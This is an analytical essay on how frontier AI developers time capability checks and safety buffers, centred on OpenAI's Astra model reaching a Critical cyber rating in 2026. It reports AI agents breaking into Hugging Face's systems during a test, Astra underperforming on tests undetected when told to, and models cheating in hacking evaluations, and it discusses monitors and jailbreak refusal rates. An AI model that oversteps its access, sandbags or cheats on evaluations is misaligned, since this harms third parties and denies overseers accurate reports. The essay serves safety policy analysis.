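The argument from competition explains why Anthropic stopped promising to pause unilaterally, but it does little to explain why the company also dropped the compute step. Testing after every fourfold rise in compute takes staff time and computing power, but a company can do it whatever its competitors do, and can publish the results without promising to stop. The ambiguity of the tests is a better explanation. But a test that can't establish whether a model is dangerous may still show how much it has improved since the last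 test, which is what someone checking for a large jump needs to know.

The rewrite also removed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, which was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. The framework therefore has no formal marker at that level for models progressing towards automating research. A new threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings partly overlaps with the removed one, because it applies to models with only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

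The thresholds have also changed since February. Besides the two changes to automated research, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May. The old threshold covered models that significantly help a capable team make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. The new one covers models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. This describes the danger more clearly, but when a threshold changes, earlier estimates of how far a model was from it no longer apply, and testers have to make new ones.

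Outsiders have few ways to check the estimates. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. It must commission an external review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and the company has been running trial reviews voluntarily.

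Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a new document within about three months, though both were also responding to new laws or to changes in their thinking about risk.

### Google DeepMind adds a lower level

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The new version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. These levels are below the Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level needs safeguards in proportion to the lesser danger.

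There are two so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Hacking and harmful manipulation have only critical levels.

A lower level could work as a safety buffer if models reliably reached it some time before the critical one. The weapons level comes closest to providing such a buffer, because both levels describe the same kind of help to the same kinds of people and differ only in the amount of harm. A model that reached the tracked level would already have some safeguards as it approached the critical one. But the framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, also criticises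 this gap. If the two levels are less than 5.9-fold apart in effective compute, a model could pass both in six months at the 35-fold rate.

The stealth level gives less warning of the critical levels in its field, which concern models that speed up or automate AI research. A model might become very good at research without becoming stealthy, or the other way round. Reaching the stealth level does help with timing, because Google DeepMind must then periodically assess misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses, though it does not specify how often.

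Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, that the new levels are meant to help the company find less extreme risks sooner. The company did not present them as a safety buffer. Early warning of a critical level still comes from the alert thresholds, which the company defines only for critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level without any planned early warning.

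A new glossary describes the alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. If that meant a factor of 1.2, for example, the buffer between them would cover 30 days of progress at ninefold a year and less than three weeks at 35-fold. According to the same entry, the thresholds should allow for a model reaching a critical level before the next assessment. With several months between assessments, that would require a much larger buffer than "marginally" suggests. If a model triggers an alert but is judged to be far from the critical level, the company may also move the alert threshold, so a mistaken judgement could shrink the buffer.

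Version 3.1 improves the schedule of checks more than the buffer. Google DeepMind now typically checks for a material rise in capability after each post-training run, whereas in version 3.0 it only suggested that it might. It compares the new model with the last one that was fully assessed, which confirms that small gains since that assessment count cumulatively. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests at that point.

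These comparisons matter because of how Google DeepMind defines a new model. Two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A version whose reasoning improved greatly through later training alone would therefore not trigger the full assessment that the company requires before a new model's first release. Staff would have to notice the improvement and judge that it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. They would easily notice a large jump in general test scores, but a gain confined to one dangerous skill might not show up unless the company also ran the lighter tests.

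### OpenAI reviews its reports every six months

In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its legal duties in California and under the European code of practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the release triggers from 2025 still apply.

The document's firmest rule on timing is that every model it covers goes through automated tests before deployment, as under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may also assess risks during development and after release, but gives no schedule. The document covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

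OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its risk report on each of its most capable models, with the same three exceptions as the European code. If something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, OpenAI will also do a new assessment and then update the report as appropriate.

The six-monthly decision limits how long a report can go without review. It applies to models already in use and doesn't require new tests. An exception applies when a more capable model is due in less than a month, so the company doesn't have to describe a model it is about to replace. But if that release slipped by three months, the old report could be nine months old or more when the new model arrived, and the document does not cover that case.

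Lighter tests could fill the gaps. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. This wording is weaker than the European code, which requires its signatories to run such tests at suitable trigger points. However, the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, and the version for regulators may be more definite.

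OpenAI's tiers don't include an intermediate one to warn that a model is approaching the Preparedness Framework's High level. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 1 covers models that give anything from no more help than a search engine to minor help for experts. Tier 2 begins where a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon, which is also where the High level begins.

OpenAI does promise "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The size of such a margin depends on how uncertain the testers are, as it did in Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI gives no figure for it.

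## August to December 2026: large capability jumps meet the existing checks

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a harder case for its practice of treating a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model it was testing and had not yet released, might have reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had come to this view the night before, after evaluations "over the past few days".

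A model is Critical in this field if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

*Path to Astra* (2026), a statement OpenAI published on 1 September, says that the company first released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February. The step from High to a possible Critical therefore took about six months. OpenAI's framework had never defined the size of that step. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk reports, so those reviews alone could have missed the whole step. It identified Astra as possibly Critical because it also tested the model before release. It did not explain whether a forecast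 had prompted the tests or they were part of ordinary release preparations.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Astra's results came soon after a serious accident during an internal hacking test, when agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to both events. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs had resumed, partly to gather evidence about the models' behavior. Some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other Astra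 tasks were still waiting.

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards for that level. Instead, on 7 August it announced stricter security requirements and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them.

Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. Read literally, it never applied, because OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, when it also judged the safeguards sufficient. But in May, the company had said that a safety margin could mean, for example, treating such cases as crossings. On that reading, the rule applied from 7 August, and OpenAI complied only if the short list of measures it published that day counts as a specification.

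Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the framework and calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's account on 1 September ties the pause more closely to the Hugging Face accident. This makes the pause weaker evidence that a capability alarm can stop training, because a real break-in had already given the company a strong reason to stop.

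### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At launch the model would do defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked its more advanced hacking functions, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use those functions first, and OpenAI planned to admit more security professionals later through its Daybreak programme.

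The company also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. On a set of prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including automatic monitors that can stop a task partway through, have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so, and OpenAI itself decided that this protection was enough.

### Did the check work?

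There is a good case that it did. OpenAI found the problem before release and acted before it had proof. It delayed parts of Astra's development at considerable cost, and no law seems to have forced it to. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The warning came early enough for misuse by customers, because the framework requires safeguards against it only by the time of release.

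The 7 August alarm probably came too late for risks during development, because a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in training. Further tests confirmed by 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had held back its largest runs in the meantime, so the model probably had most of that ability by 7 August. If so, no margin remained when the alarm went off, which makes this an overshoot.

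The safeguards weren't ready either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its controls after the Hugging Face accident, found soon afterwards that Astra might be Critical, and then tightened them again. Before the accident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. For a time, the models its researchers used had weaker safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI later found that the public safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in.

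The alarm would have had to come early enough for OpenAI to prepare its safeguards. OpenAI took 25 days to get from the first warning to safeguards it considered sufficient, although some of the work had begun before the warning. A modest buffer would cover that time if models improved evenly, but a new model can bring several months of progress at once, so the buffer has to cover a whole generation's improvement.

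More frequent testing would have helped, but the tests themselves can cause accidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A developer that tests a strong hacking model twice as often has twice as many chances for an accident, unless it isolates the tests properly.

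### A framework under revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version had apparently not come out by early December. In its 17 November system card for the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI still rated them as Critical under the existing framework.

In the meantime, the company has added requirements that are not in the 2025 text. An Astra model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it as a coding agent, and once it passes, only a restricted group gets access at first. This check applies to internal use, whereas the framework's main triggers concern releases.

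OpenAI also monitors every training run and test involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by roughly 20 percent.

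Monitoring is attractive when capability is rising fast because it has no gaps between checks. Unlike a capability test, though, it shows only what a model is doing and not what it could do, so a dangerous new skill will trigger no alert until the model tries to use it.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to do badly on tests, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these tests were artificial and that Astra was otherwise more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. Still, a model that can hide its ability could score below any warning level. Version 2 allows for a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability, but only when OpenAI catches the model underperforming on purpose.

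### From no successes to no failures

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, measured the same jump as an outside evaluator. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

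| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

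Small samples can exaggerate a contrast like this. Eleven successes in a row are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 76 percent. If the institute had given GPT-5.6 Sol twelve attempts and all had failed, its true rate could have been as high as 22 percent. The institute also thought that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. Even so, a rise from 22 to 76 percent in one generation would be very large.

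The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automatic defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, though no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The test was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and, unlike in earlier simulations, the testers had not planted a weak route for them to find.

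So the results do not show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a defended company. They still support OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra, as the institute concluded, because the models were given a broad goal and planned and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. The institute described the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected it to stay difficult for longer, but the models solved it the first time anyone used it. Once every model passes a test, its success rate can no longer warn of the next jump. Speed can still show progress, as it did here when the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

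### Did partial scores rise more smoothly?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a test that counts only complete success can make gradual improvement look sudden. The best evidence on Astra comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can sustain a whole attack.

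| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The success rate roughly doubled on most of these tests, which is much more gradual than a rise from zero to 100 percent. Astra also still has room to improve on the elite challenges. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not reliably indicate how close a model is to the next level.

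A smoother measure gives early warning only if it starts rising before the model becomes dangerous, and in this case it mostly did not. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar or slightly higher. A forecaster comparing those two models in July would have had little reason to expect Astra's scores.

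An earlier simulation, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, shows gradual progress more clearly. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

If every step is equally hard and a model stops at its first failure, an average of 16 completed steps implies about a 95.4 percent chance of success on each step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6 percent. That increase raises the chance of completing all 32 steps from about 22 percent to 46 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this calculation is only a rough fit, but a tester who counted steps could have anticipated the first complete success.

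Capability also jumped between versions of the same model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A developer that ran full tests only on each new named model would have missed this improvement.

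Counting steps is harder on a network like Zero Energy, which has no planted route. The testers have no fixed list of steps, and two models may take different paths. As tests become more realistic, testers may therefore learn less about the models that fail them.

General ability also rose sharply. On the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar problems, called the model "a meaningful step change". This suggests that a check triggered by general test scores, like Google DeepMind's, would have flagged such a model at the end of a training run.

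In 2024, Anthropic defended its lack of a buffer by saying that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Astra is a strong reason to want such predictions now, though GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how easily one could have been wrong.

### What three and six months now bring

METR's time horizon is one way to compare calendar intervals with measured progress. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. In METR's original data, it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was 3.6 months by November 2026.

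The AI Security Institute makes a similar estimate for the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its estimate three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

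| Gap between checks | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.7 months (hacking) | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 3 months | 1.35x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.4x | 3.2x |
| 7 months | 2x | 2.8x | 3.8x |

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks and sets the alarm at 20 hours. A model just below the alarm would need one doubling to reach 40 hours. At the old pace that would take 7 months, so a check every six months would catch it in time. At the new pace it would take 3.6 months, and after six months the model would be at about 63 hours. The developer would have to test every three months or lower the alarm to about 12 hours.

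These multiples of the time horizon can't be compared directly with the old buffers in effective compute, because nobody has established how much effective compute it takes to double the time horizon. A 3.2-fold rise in the time horizon therefore can't be treated as using up about half of a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

Progress is also less steady than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6, which reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Even a 3.6-month doubling time would give only about a 1.6-fold rise over that period, but the actual rise was 2.4-fold, enough to exceed a twofold buffer within a single model generation.

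The measurements are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so the whole rise to 12 hours is only slightly larger than that uncertainty. METR had timed humans on 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. By November, METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Combining that figure with the 12 hours from February would give a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate.

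Raising the amount of computing allowed in a test also changes both how capable models appear and how fast the leading ones seem to improve, according to summaries in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could inflate scores if testers didn't catch it.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. Developers therefore cannot use a time horizon to tell when a model becomes dangerous in biology, or even in hacking. It's more useful for tracking how fast capabilities are improving. If the doubling time falls by half, a developer has good reason to halve its testing interval, whatever its thresholds are.

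The pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on Time Horizon 1.1, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold growth a year.

### Progress that the public cannot see

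METR's November figures describe public models, while developers train stronger ones. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra, six days before it released the first version. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If it came from that run, its training had restarted about 80 days before the public could use it. At a 3.6-month doubling time, time horizon grows 1.7-fold in 80 days, which nearly uses up a twofold buffer before any release check is due.

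Outside testing also tends to come at the end of this period. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, four days before OpenAI published its system card. The testing could inform the release, but it came too late to help protect the model during training.

METR had extensive access at Anthropic for an assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings and reports that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

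This range makes it very hard to choose an interval. If effective compute previously grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, six months would have brought a threefold rise. At 1.3 times that rate, six months brings a 4.2-fold rise, at double the rate a ninefold rise, and at triple the rate a 27-fold rise. The old sixfold buffer would cover the 4.2-fold rise but fall far short of the 27-fold one.

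The central estimate is also close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires the pace of progress to double. But METR compared the current pace with that of a recent period, when AI may already have helped, while Anthropic measures its threshold against progress without significant help from AI. The assessment therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

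Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were certain which was right.
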